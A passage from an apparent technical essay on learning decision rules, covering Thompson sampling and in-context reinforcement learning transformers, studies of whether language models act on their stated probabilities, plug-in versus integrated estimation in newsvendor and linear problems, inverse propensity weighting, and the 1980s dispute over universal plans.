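| The action most likely to be best (A) | 4.00 |
| An action drawn with the predicted probabilities | 2.64 |
| The action with the highest expected value (B) | 0.60 |

The same problem arises in the umbrella example when there is no forecast. Leaving the umbrella at home turns out best on 70% of such days, so a label predictor would output "leave it", even though leaving it has an average loss of 1.20 and carrying it has a loss of 1.00.

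The middle row of the table describes a well-known method for repeated choices called *Thompson sampling*, or posterior sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis about the world from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The probability that it takes A is therefore the total posterior probability of the hypotheses under which A is best, here 0.6. The label-trained network outputs this same probability, so drawing an action from its predictions is Thompson sampling, even though the network never explicitly draws a hypothesis or updates a posterior.

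When a choice is repeated, the randomness makes the agent try options it is unsure about, and its choices become less random as evidence accumulates. If a single trial revealed the better action, the agent would incur the expected shortfall of 2.64 once and none afterwards. In a one-off decision, the randomness only lowers the expected value, because the agent has no later round in which to use what it learns.

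Ortega and colleagues therefore give two training procedures. One uses log loss on an expert's actions and yields a Thompson sampler. The other uses rewards and yields a Bayes-optimal policy, which they consider far harder to learn because the value of a current action depends on how well the agent acts later. Even in the first procedure, the network picks the actions during training, not the expert. Copying an expert who knows more than the learner causes additional problems.

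Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea behind the first procedure to a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. They called it the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). For each training example, the designer draws a task, collects a record of actions and rewards from it, and labels the record with the task's optimal action. The transformer learns to predict the label from the record. Any policy can collect the record, even one that chooses at random. Lee and colleagues saw DPT as a practical way to do posterior sampling, which people often criticise for the amount of computation needed to update a posterior and sample from it.

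Training on optimal labels requires a way to obtain them. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) trained similar transformers without them, using only comparisons of which of two actions or sequences of actions was better. Whether comparisons lose the margins, as labels do, depends on how noisy the comparisons are. The paper used synthetic comparisons generated with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better option wins more consistently the larger its advantage. In the example above, A would win about 73% of comparisons when it was better by 1 unit, and B would win nearly all of them when it was better by 10 units, so B would win 56% overall. But if the advantages were 10 and 100 units, the better option would win nearly every time in both cases, and A would again win 60% overall.

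### Two tests of Bayesian consistency

The theory behind DPT assumes a sufficiently expressive network and unlimited training data. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without those assumptions. They trained DPT and two variants on three kinds of bandit problem and checked two properties that any posterior sampler must have.

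One of them follows from the coin example. If two records have the same sufficient statistic, they give the same posterior, so the agent must choose each action with the same probability after both. In a simple bandit problem, the sufficient statistic is the number of times the agent tried each option and the total reward from it. Chen and colleagues changed the records in two ways that preserve these totals. They sorted the entries from the lowest reward to the highest, or they replaced each option's rewards with its average plus a little noise that cancels out. Then they compared the transformer's action probabilities before and after the change, across 5,000 problems. (With yes-or-no rewards, only sorting makes sense.)

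The other property is that an agent cannot expect its beliefs to drift in a known direction. Before hearing the forecast, the commuter puts the chance of rain at 30%. The forecast will move that to 63% with probability 0.38 or to 10% with probability 0.62, and the average weighted by those probabilities is again 30%. A quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value is called a *martingale*. A posterior sampler's action probabilities have this property as long as it draws the simulated future from its own beliefs. DPT predicts only actions, so it can't simulate future rewards, but its two variants can. DPT′ predicts the best action and the reward from it, and GDPT predicts the next action and reward in a record that a Thompson sampler produced. Chen and colleagues had each variant continue a record thousands of times and compared its average action probabilities at the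 end with those at the start.

DPT failed all 56 versions of the sufficient-statistic test at the 5% significance level, and its largest p-value was 0.0002. Its two variants, DPT′ and GDPT, also failed every version of that test. DPT′ failed the martingale test every time, and GDPT failed it all but twice. Yet in one kind of bandit problem with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's losses closely followed those of Thompson sampling, both when it gathered its own data and when it worked from a fixed record. DPT′ also came close to Thompson sampling on fixed records in that problem. Good performance is therefore poor evidence that a network updates its beliefs consistently.

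Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the entries could not affect the output. Both networks still failed when the rewards changed, and DPT′ still failed the martingale test, so sensitivity to order is not the main cause of these failures.

There are reasons not to read too much into these failures. With 5,000 comparisons, even a small discrepancy can produce a tiny p-value. Sorting 500 rewards into ascending order also creates a record that practically never occurs in training, so training gave it almost no weight, and the theory doesn't guarantee Bayes-optimal actions there. An agent that calculated a posterior would still pass the sorting test, which is one practical advantage of calculating it. The martingale test may also misjudge DPT′, which learned to predict the reward of the *best* action. That reward tends to be higher than the reward of an action that DPT′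 merely guesses is best, so its simulated future rewards may be too high even if its training succeeded perfectly. GDPT doesn't have this problem, and its failures are harder to dismiss.

### When the world departs from the training distribution

*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies a mixed design in which a network predicts what will happen next and the agent takes the best action given that prediction. The paper measures regret against the best fixed action in hindsight, averaged over the rounds. If the network has learned the true process perfectly, the agent's expected regret is at most zero. It can be negative because an agent that adapts may beat every fixed action.

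The guarantee no longer holds against an adversary. If a network always gives the next bit a one-in-three chance of being 1, an agent who wants to guess correctly will guess 0 every time, and an adversary who plays only 1s will make every guess wrong. More generally, an adversary can exploit any agent that responds deterministically to its predictions.

Mohri and colleagues show how to fix this. The agent randomises its actions slightly, favouring better ones, and keeps a running total of its regret. It uses the original predictions until its regret exceeds what chance would explain, then switches to predictions based on counts of what has happened so far, much like the formula for the coin. On the original process the switch hardly ever happens, so the predictions barely change, but average regret now shrinks towards zero whatever the adversary does.

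Mohri and colleagues prove that a network limited to a fixed number of recent events sometimes cannot both stay close to the original predictions and keep regret low, because two processes can produce the same short stretches of events and still differ almost all the time in what comes next. A somewhat longer window makes the repair possible again.

Mohri and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 1,024 bits in which the probability of a 1 was 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second. They then tested the networks on eight processes, including ones with a constant or drifting probability. The repaired network had vanishing regret on all eight, and on its own training process it kept the original's regret of about −0.16. Its prediction for each bit differed from the original's by about 0.02 on average, slightly more than the 0.016 difference between two ordinary networks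 trained from different random starts.

Deployment can differ from training even without an adversary. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that agents trained on records of expert behaviour often do much worse at deployment, when the record contains their own clumsier attempts. They also report that early memory-based agents did well only on tasks similar to the training tasks, which raised the suspicion that these agents simply recognised the nearest training task and acted as if they were in it. They contrast these agents with the transformers of Laskin and colleagues (2023), which nearly matched standard bandit algorithms on problems designed so that the best policies from training would do badly. Coverage of the exact task may therefore matter less if training has taught the network a general method of learning, though Moeini and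 colleagues consider it an open problem why only some training does this.

### Do language models act on the probabilities they state?

Developers don't train general-purpose language models with the five steps at the start of this section, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the models' decisions are Bayes-optimal. But unlike an umbrella rule, a language model can state a probability when asked, so experimenters can check whether its choices follow from that probability.

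Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, ran a strict version of this check on six small models. They wrote 200 cases from 20 datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and education. In one, a student has passed none of nine first-year courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. If $c_{FP}$ is the cost of acting needlessly and $c_{FN}$ the cost of failing to act, acting is right when the probability is at least

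$$p^{*} = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

which is 0.091 for the student. (For the umbrella the two costs are 1 and 3, since carrying it on a wet day saves 3, and the threshold is 0.25 as before.) Yamin and colleagues varied the costs and described each decision in eight equivalent ways, for instance as an insurance purchase or a bet. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability that they stated in the same answer. Larger models did hardly any better.

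Other studies report more favourable results, partly because they apply weaker standards of rationality. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts for tasks at which they might fail. It found their decisions approximately rational given their reported chances of success, but it allowed each model its own attitude to risk, represented by any utility function that increases with profit. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) used medical diagnosis tasks and allowed any utilities, as well as some randomness. It tested whether the stated probability captures all the information the model has that is relevant to its decision. If it does, then among patients with the same stated probability, the model's choice should not help predict who is ill. Models often failed this test, though the strongest failed it by small margins.

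A single degree of belief seems to explain the answers of more capable models better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then tried to explain all 16 answers about each case with a single inferred degree of belief. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from one group of answers ranked the others correctly in 80–95% of comparisons. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of that predictive power.

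Weaker models were noisier and more sensitive to wording. Many of them required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds in its instructions. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models still have something like degrees of belief, but don't reliably translate them into numbers. Their results are consistent with those of Yamin and colleagues if the small models in the stricter test estimate probabilities roughly correctly but weigh the stakes badly.

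*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes that different losses can explain the same choice if the probabilities differ, so anyone who wants to infer a model's values from its choices first has to establish the probabilities behind those choices.

### Does writing out the calculation help?

Yamin and colleagues also told the models to estimate the probability, match the costs to the actions and compare the expected values before choosing. For three of the more capable models, the share of choices that contradicted the stated probability fell to 5–8%. The other models still went wrong on 15–50% of items, even though some of the tests included a worked example. Writing out the calculation therefore helps a great deal if the model can do it correctly.

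It is much less useful against another fault, which is that the models' probabilities changed when the costs appeared, although the evidence was the same. Adjusted for random variation, the shift was 0.16 to 0.24 when the models answered directly and 0.10 to 0.27 when they reasoned in writing. With a threshold of 0.091, a shift of that size can easily reverse the decision. The model may then do the arithmetic correctly and still make the wrong choice, because the costs have changed a probability that should depend only on the evidence.

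The reasoning text can also change the belief less systematically. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A stated probability may therefore reflect one line of reasoning as much as the model as a whole.

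Yamin and colleagues reduced both faults by fine-tuning the models (training them further on specific examples) to keep the probability they had given before seeing any costs and to choose the action that followed from it. The three models that had done best with written reasoning now misapplied the costs on fewer than 2% of items when the costs were described in familiar ways. The improvement carried over well to new subjects, such as a different branch of medicine or finance, but less well to unfamiliar descriptions of the costs, where some fine-tuned models did worse than they had with written reasoning alone. The training target was each model's own probability, so this training makes choices consistent with beliefs but doesn't make the beliefs more accurate.

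In a last experiment, Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of the items and replaced them with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. A probability alone doesn't determine which action is best, so the right response was to name the missing cost and decline to choose. Before fine-tuning, models answering directly recognised which costs were present or missing on only 11–43% of items. Fine-tuning raised this to at least 93% for five of the six models, but models trained both to check for missing costs and to choose an action made worse decisions when nothing was missing. Five of the six models did best when the work was split between two fine-tuned copies. One checked whether the costs were there and passed complete cases to the other, which did the calculation. Together they handled 88–99% of items correctly.

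## Whether to learn the decision directly or estimate a model first

Without a simulator to generate as many training cases as a network needs, a designer has to choose how to use a fixed set of records. They can fit a separate model of the world and use it to choose actions, which is the plug-in method, or they can fit the decision rule directly. If no unrecorded confounder has biased the records, which option produces better decisions from the same data depends mainly on how accurate the model is.

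### Vapnik's advice

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, argued in 1982 for learning the decision directly. *Active Few-Shot Fine-Tuning* (2024) quotes his advice to "not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". In the umbrella example, the more general problem is to find the probability of rain after each forecast. Someone who knows that probability can decide about umbrellas of any weight, but the commuter only needs to know whether it is above 0.25.

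The advice to learn the decision directly is meant for scarce data, and *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) restates it with that condition. A general model is more complex, so it is more likely to overfit, which means fitting accidents of the sample. Vapnik points out in *Crucial questions of theory* that if it takes $N$ numbers to describe a smooth function of one variable, it takes $N^d$ to describe an equally smooth function of $d$ variables. With $N = 10$ and $d = 6$, that is a million numbers to estimate. Vapnik contrasts classical statistics, which tries to identify the unknown function, with a theory that only tries to imitate it. Cherkassky (2007) teaches the same advice as the "Keep-It-Direct Principle".

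*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* accepts the advice to learn the decision directly for anyone who wants one specific relationship, but defends estimating a general model first. Someone who studies images of faces in general learns the shapes of eyebrows and nostrils, and that knowledge helps to detect faces. A general model can therefore extract information from the data that a narrow one discards.

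### Decision error and estimation error

Suppose a treatment would improve a patient's outcome by 1 unit, so the right decision is to give it. One model estimates the effect at +5 and another at −0.5. The first model has the larger squared error (16 against 2.25), but it leads the doctor to give the treatment. The second leads the doctor to withhold it, and the patient misses the 1-unit improvement. Choosing the model with the lower squared error would therefore lead to the wrong decision.

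Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, use a comparison of this kind to argue that accurate effect estimates aren't necessary for good decisions. Their business example is a firm that wants to send an offer to every customer whose chance of buying it would raise by at least 1 percentage point. If the true effect on a customer is 3 points, an estimate of 10 does no harm. They recommend training on the quality of the treatment decisions where possible. One way is to treat the problem as classification, with the outcomes as weights, so that costly mistakes count for more. (Plain labels for the best action leave those costs out, as the example with actions A and B showed.)

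But the example only shows which of two finished models to prefer, not which kind of training will produce the better one. A method that makes all its errors smaller will usually also put fewer estimates on the wrong side of the threshold. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) argues that accuracy and decision quality are not inherently at odds. For problems with linear or quadratic objectives, it shows that one can find the change to a model that would lower regret by taking the change that would lower squared error and filtering out the parts that don't affect the decision.

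A compromise is to keep the estimate but reconsider the threshold. The umbrella threshold of 0.25 is right for the true probability of rain, but a different threshold may work better for an estimate that contains errors. People usually choose a prediction method first and a threshold afterwards. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) studies choosing them together.

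### Three ways to stock a bakery

A baker has to decide each morning how many loaves to bake before knowing the demand. If the baker makes $w$ loaves and customers want $z$, the cost is

$$c(w,z) = h\,\max(w-z,\,0) + b\,\max(z-w,\,0)$$

where $h$ is the cost of an unsold loaf and $b$ the cost of a missed sale. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Let $h$ be 1 and $b$ be 3. The best batch is then the one that demand exceeds on one day in four. The baker keeps records of demand on $n$ past days, including the customers who left empty-handed.

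*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to use such records. Two of them need a family of models, each with a parameter $\theta$ and a probability $p_\theta(z)$ for each level of demand $z$. Here $w_\theta$ is the batch that would be best if the model with parameter $\theta$ were true.

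| Method | What it does with the records |
|---|---|
| Estimate then optimise (the plug-in method) | finds the $\theta$ with the highest $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_\theta(z_i)$, then bakes $w_\theta$ |
| Integrated estimation and optimisation | finds the $\theta$ with the lowest $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c(w_\theta, z_i)$, then bakes $w_\theta$ |
| Sample average approximation | finds the $w$ with the lowest $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c(w, z_i)$ and bakes it |

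Suppose the baker sells white and brown loaves and assumes that demand for each follows a bell curve with the same unknown mean and a standard deviation of 20. Under that model, the best batch of each is the mean plus 13.5 loaves.

The plug-in method averages all the past demand figures, white and brown together, and adds 13.5. The integrated method also adds 13.5 to a mean, but it uses the mean that would have led to the lowest costs on past days. The resulting number to bake is the one that three quarters of all the past figures fall below. The sample average method uses no model. For each kind of loaf, it sets the number to bake at the level that three quarters of that loaf's own past figures fall below.

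If the baker also sees a weather forecast each morning, the sample average method has to be extended, because exactly the same evidence may never come up twice. The baker has to choose a class of rules, such as linear functions from temperature to batch size, and find the one with the lowest past cost. This rule maps evidence directly to action. The integrated method lies between learning such a rule and estimating a model first. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* describes designs of this type as using feedback from the optimisation during training while keeping the optimisation as a separate step.

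### When the model is right

The table gives the average daily regret for both kinds of loaf together, calculated with large-sample approximations. The middle column shows the regret when the baker's assumptions are true. In the right-hand column, the true means are 110 for white and 90 for brown, and the standard deviation is 40.

| Method | Model right, 100 days of records | Model wrong, unlimited records |
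|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.13 | 9.9 |
| Integrated | 0.24 | 3.1 |
| Sample average | 0.47 | 0 |

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that both orderings hold in general. If the family of models contains the true distribution, the regret of all three methods shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, with the plug-in method best, the integrated method second and the sample average method worst (ties are possible). This ranking holds for the whole distribution of regret as well as the average. In the limit, the chance that $n$ times the regret exceeds any given amount is no higher for the plug-in method than for the integrated method, and no higher for the integrated method than for the sample average method.

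The theorem assumes independent records from an unchanging distribution, an expected cost that varies smoothly with the decision, and a single best decision. The conditions of the basic version also imply that the model has no more parameters than there are quantities to decide. Elmachtoub and colleagues extend the results to problems with constraints and to decisions that depend on evidence. They saw similar trends with smaller samples in experiments on stocking and investment problems.

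The proof starts from the fact that the expected cost is flat at its minimum. With one parameter, a small error in $\theta$ therefore costs an amount proportional to its square:

$$\text{regret} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,H\,(\hat\theta - \theta_0)^2$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the true parameter and $H$ measures how sharply the cost curves upwards. $H$ is the same for the plug-in and integrated methods, so the one with smaller errors in $\theta$ has lower regret. The plug-in method uses maximum likelihood estimation, which in large samples achieves the smallest possible variance, given by the Cramér–Rao bound.

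In the bakery, an average uses the exact size of every demand figure, while the level that three quarters of the figures fall below depends mostly on how many lie on each side of it. The estimate of that level has 1.86 times the variance of the average, so the integrated method needs 86% more days of records to reach the same regret. The sample average method needs twice as many days as the integrated method, because it can't use the figures for brown loaves when deciding about white ones. The two methods would choose the same batch if the baker sold only one kind of loaf. Vapnik's advice fails here because estimating mean demand, the more general problem, makes better use of the data than estimating the level directly.

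### When the model is wrong

In the right-hand column of the table, the best batches are 137 white loaves and 117 brown. With unlimited records, the sample average method finds these batches, but the plug-in method still gives 113.5 of each. The integrated method gives about 128 of each, the best possible when the model forces both batches to be the same size. To do so, it has to set mean demand at 114, although the records average 100. This false mean partly makes up for the false standard deviation, so it leads to better decisions than the true mean would, but it would be misleading as a forecast of demand.

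This reversal is also a theorem in the 2023 paper, but it involves an awkward jump. With enough data, the integrated method overtakes the plug-in method even if the model is only very slightly wrong, and nearly every model is slightly wrong. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, therefore study how much misspecification it takes with a limited number of records. They split the regret into three parts:

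$$\text{regret} \approx \kappa + \frac{A}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{B}{n}$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the regret that remains with unlimited records, while $A$ and $B$ depend on which records happen to be sampled. The integrated method's $\kappa$ is never higher than the plug-in method's, and its $A$ is always zero. When the plug-in method uses a wrong model, its $A$ generally varies around zero, which makes its regret less predictable. Elmachtoub and colleagues call these two advantages of the integrated method a "universal double benefit". But the plug-in method tends to have a lower $B$ when its model is nearly right, and with few records $B/n$ can be the largest part of the regret.

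Suppose the baker is right about everything except the standard deviation, which is 22 instead of 20. The plug-in method then has a $\kappa$ of about 0.105 and an average $B$ of about 14, while the integrated method has a $\kappa$ of zero and an average $B$ of about 26. The plug-in method therefore has the lower average regret until the baker has about 114 days of records, after which the integrated method does. If the standard deviation were 40, the integrated method would have the lower average regret almost at once.

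The designer can also choose a more flexible model. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) recounts that Bertsimas and Kallus (2020) studied plug-in methods that assume no particular family of distributions. These methods weight each past case by how closely its evidence resembles that of the present case, then choose the action with the lowest weighted average cost. With enough data, some of them become optimal.

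### Why the gap can be larger in linear problems

In the bakery, a slightly wrong batch costs slightly more. When the decision is instead a choice between a few distinct options, such as routes for a delivery van, a small error in an estimate usually doesn't change which option is chosen. In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) study problems in which the cost is a linear function of the decision, which include choices of this kind. They find that the plug-in method's regret can shrink at a faster rate with more data than the integrated method's.

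In their simplest example, the agent sees a number $x$, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, then picks $z = -1$ or $z = 1$ and incurs a loss of $Y \times z$, where $Y$ is $x$ plus random noise. The best choice is −1 when $x$ is positive and 1 when it is negative. The designer knows that the expected value of $Y$ rises one for one with $x$, but doesn't know that it crosses zero at $x = 0$, and has to estimate the crossing point from $n$ records of $x$ and $Y$.

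The plug-in method estimates the crossing point as the average of $x - Y$. If the estimate is off by $\theta$, the agent chooses wrongly only when $x$ falls between 0 and $\theta$. That happens in a fraction $\theta/2$ of cases, with an average loss of $\theta$, so the regret is $\theta^2/2$. With $n$ records and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average regret is $\sigma^2/(2n)$. The integrated method picks the crossing point with the lowest cost on past records. Hu and colleagues simulated it with up to 2,048 records and found that its regret fell roughly as $n^{-2/3}$. At these rates, cutting the regret to a hundredth takes 100 times as many records with the plug-in method and 1,000 times as many with the integrated one.

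The difference arises because the plug-in method uses information that the integrated method can't. Moving the crossing point within the gap between two neighbouring recorded values of $x$ changes none of the past decisions, so the past costs stay the same and can't show which position is better. The plug-in method uses each $Y$'s distance from the line, so every record helps to locate the crossing point.

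How fast the regret falls depends on how often the agent faces a near-tie. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap in expected cost between the best option and the next best. Hu and colleagues assume that the probability of a gap between 0 and $\delta$ is at most proportional to $\delta^\alpha$. A high $\alpha$ means that near-ties are rare. If the model is right and some technical conditions hold, their bounds on regret, leaving out logarithmic factors, are

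$$n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2}} \ \text{(plug-in)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}} \ \text{(integrated)}$$

In the example, $\alpha$ is 1, so the bounds are $n^{-1}$ and $n^{-2/3}$. If nothing limits the near-ties, $\alpha$ is 0 and both bounds are $n^{-1/2}$. Earlier theory covered only this worst case, so it did not show the difference. Hu and colleagues argue that any specific problem has some limit on its near-ties, so the faster rates are relevant in practice.

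The next test was to find the cheapest route across a grid with 40 streets, where the costs depended on five observed quantities. Exact integrated estimation was too hard to compute, so the test used a well-known approximation to it. The plug-in method did better with a correct model. The approximation did better with a linear model that was too simple, though even the best rule available from a bad model can be a poor one. With a flexible model, the plug-in method did better again and came close to its performance with the correct model. This suggests that designers should usually estimate first if they are free to use a flexible model. They have more reason to train on the decisions if they have to use a simple one, perhaps so that people can follow how it works.

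Hu and colleagues also mention an advantage of the direct route in non-linear problems with many possible decisions. The plug-in method may then have to estimate a whole probability distribution for every piece of evidence, whereas in a linear problem it only has to estimate average costs. A rule that outputs the decision can be much simpler than those distributions.

### Weighting the outcomes in logged data

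The baker's records show what every possible batch would have cost. Logged data show only the outcome of the action taken, so a designer can't score a new rule simply by adding up its past costs. *Inverse propensity weighting* offers a way to do so without a model of outcomes. It keeps the cases in which the old system happened to take the action that the new rule recommends, and divides each outcome by the probability with which the old system took that action:

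$$\hat V(\delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_i = \delta(x_i)\}}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\,u_i$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the new rule and the old system choose the same action and 0 otherwise, $\pi_0$ is the old system's probability of taking that action, and $u_i$ is the recorded utility. If the old system took an action one time in ten, each such case counts ten times, to make up for the nine in which it did something else. The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are correct and the old system had some chance of taking every action the new rule recommends.

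The estimate can also be very noisy. If the old system showed an advert to one visitor in a thousand, a single click on it counts as a thousand. Designers often cap the largest weights, which tends to favour rules that resemble the old one. A rule that never agrees with the records gets an estimated value of zero. Sakhi and Rohde (2020) note in *BLOB* that zero may be a good or bad score depending on how the designer defines the reward, so training can push a rule away from past actions or towards them for no good reason.

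Mykhaylov, Rohde and colleagues (2019), in *Three Methods for Training on Bandit Feedback*, present a more basic objection, which comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose a website gives each of 1,000 visitors a 10% chance of seeing advert B. By luck, 110 of them see it, and 11 click. The observed click rate is 10%. Inverse propensity weighting gives $11/0.1 = 110$ clicks per 1,000 visitors, or 11%, because it divides by the chance of showing the advert and ignores how often the website actually showed it. (Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000 would bring the figure back to 10%.)

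The objection rests on the *likelihood principle*, which holds that all the information in the data about an unknown quantity lies in the likelihood, the probability of the data for each possible value of that quantity. If $\beta$ describes how visitors respond, the likelihood of the records is

$$\prod_i P(x_i)\,\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)\,P(u_i \mid x_i, a_i, \beta)$$

Only the last factor depends on $\beta$. The old system's probabilities multiply the likelihood by the same amount for every $\beta$, so they don't affect how its values compare. Under the related conditionality principle, experiments nobody performed are irrelevant. Mykhaylov and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that decides whether a scientist uses an accurate or an inaccurate instrument. A scientist who used the accurate instrument should report its error, not an average over both.

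The usual reply is that weighting protects against a wrong model. The old system mostly took actions that looked good, so the records contain few cases of the others. A model that is too simple to fit everything will fit the common actions well and the rare ones badly, but the designer needs estimates for every action to choose between them. Mykhaylov and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Weighting the records improves the fit where the designer will use the model, but a flexible model fits well everywhere without weights.

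They answer that a designer should therefore use a model flexible enough to fit the truth. Defenders of weighting object that flexible models need more data. Bayesians respond by constraining such models with a prior instead of simplifying them, but a prior can also be wrong. Mykhaylov and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated shop with ten products and 2,000 to 8,000 records. Their own Bayesian method was so sensitive to its prior that a poor choice made it perform worse than every other method.

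A mathematical argument also supports using the probabilities. Robins and Ritov proved that in some problems with complicated evidence, no method that ignores the probabilities can be uniformly consistent, meaning accurate for all possible truths once the sample reaches a certain size. When almost no two visitors are alike, the response can vary in ways that the records hardly reveal, and weighting averages over this variation without modelling it. The economist Christopher Sims defended the Bayesian side in a long debate with the statistician Larry Wasserman, but Sims's own solution also used the probabilities. Rohde (2024), in *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, disagrees with both of them for that reason.

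The likelihood principle doesn't refute the reply, because it applies within a given model and can't guarantee that the model is right. Mykhaylov and colleagues themselves don't think philosophical arguments should settle the matter for recommender systems. Sakhi and Rohde cite a proof that, under regularity conditions, the Bayesian estimate is better than inverse propensity weighting in large samples. They add that real recommender logs involve so many unknowns that even terabytes of data don't count as a large sample.

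A toy problem of Rohde's has 1,000 possible user interests and 1,000 items, which makes a million combinations. For each interest, users click on the best item 0.9% of the time and on any other item 0.1% of the time. Measuring this difference with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 10,000 showings of each combination, or ten billion records in total, even if the old system picked items at random.

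Some of the information therefore has to come from elsewhere, and Sakhi and Rohde took it from ordinary browsing. If shoppers rarely look at rice and phones in the same visit, their model initially treats a phone as a poor recommendation for someone who has just viewed rice, then corrects this using clicks on actual recommendations. In simulations, it matched or beat the methods that learned only from browsing and those that learned only from past recommendations, including ones that fitted the decision rule directly.

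## How large and costly the rule must be

A rule can replace the calculation only if it is small enough to store and fast enough to apply. The umbrella rule has two entries, but the full table of actions doubles in size with every extra yes-or-no observation. With 20 observations it has about a million entries, and with 300 it has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Learning a rule for such a problem makes sense only if a much smaller function gives the same or nearly the same actions.

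### When a table shrinks to a formula

Suppose the commuter consults ten forecasters, each right 80% of the time, whose errors are independent given the weather. The full table has 1,024 entries. But every forecast of rain multiplies the odds of rain by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and every dry forecast divides them by 4, so if $k$ of the ten predict rain, the posterior odds are

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 4^{\,k-(10-k)}$$

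Carrying the umbrella is better when the odds exceed 1 to 3 (a probability of 0.25), which happens when $k$ is at least 5. The rule "carry the umbrella if at least five forecasters predict rain" can therefore replace the whole table without changing any decision.

If the forecasters differ in accuracy, the rule needs a weight for each of them and a threshold, which is still only eleven numbers. *The Compilation of Decision Models* analyses choices of this type, with two actions and conditionally independent evidence. Its method adds observations to the rule one at a time, starting with the best, and takes into account how much memory the rule uses and how long it delays the agent's action.

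### The dispute over universal plans

AI researchers argued about the size of such rules in the late 1980s. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed that a robot should carry a "universal plan" with a reaction for every situation it might meet. In one of his examples, a robot stacks blocks while a baby keeps knocking them over. A robot with a fixed sequence of steps could not continue after the first interruption, but one with a universal plan looks at the blocks and takes the action the plan gives for that situation.

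Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that almost all such plans are impossibly large. With $n$ yes-or-no sensors and $a$ actions that the plan can switch on or off, there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ possible plans. A circuit of $g$ logic gates can implement only one plan, and there are at most

$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a}$$

such circuits, because each gate is one of 16 types and each connection starts from one of $g+n$ places. Most plans therefore need a number of gates that grows exponentially with $n$. For a single decision about whether to act, setting the two counts equal gives about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and 15 billion for 40. Ginsberg concluded that an agent has "to look, to think, and only then to leap".

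The count covers arbitrary plans, most of which have no pattern. Jonsson and Backstrom's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* describes Schoppers's defence, which was that real planning problems have structure that a small plan can exploit. The rule for ten forecasters exploits structure in this way.

Ginsberg's test case was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 possible arrangements. Nils Nilsson had found a universal plan for this, but Ginsberg pointed out that it relied on special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with a program called Blockhead that solved the fruitcake problem efficiently. Ginsberg's point about sensors still seems right, because any rule is small if one of its inputs is already the answer. A fair measure of a rule's size has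 to include whatever computes its inputs.

The two sides were closer than the title of Ginsberg's article suggests. Although he called universal planning an almost universally bad idea, he conceded that an agent might well plan in advance for all the reasonably likely situations, and even the vaguely likely ones. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers (1989) described universal plans as stored reactions that save time but use more space, and agreed that both extremes were undesirable. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg likewise distinguished plans that cover every situation from caches that mainly store the results of earlier planning.

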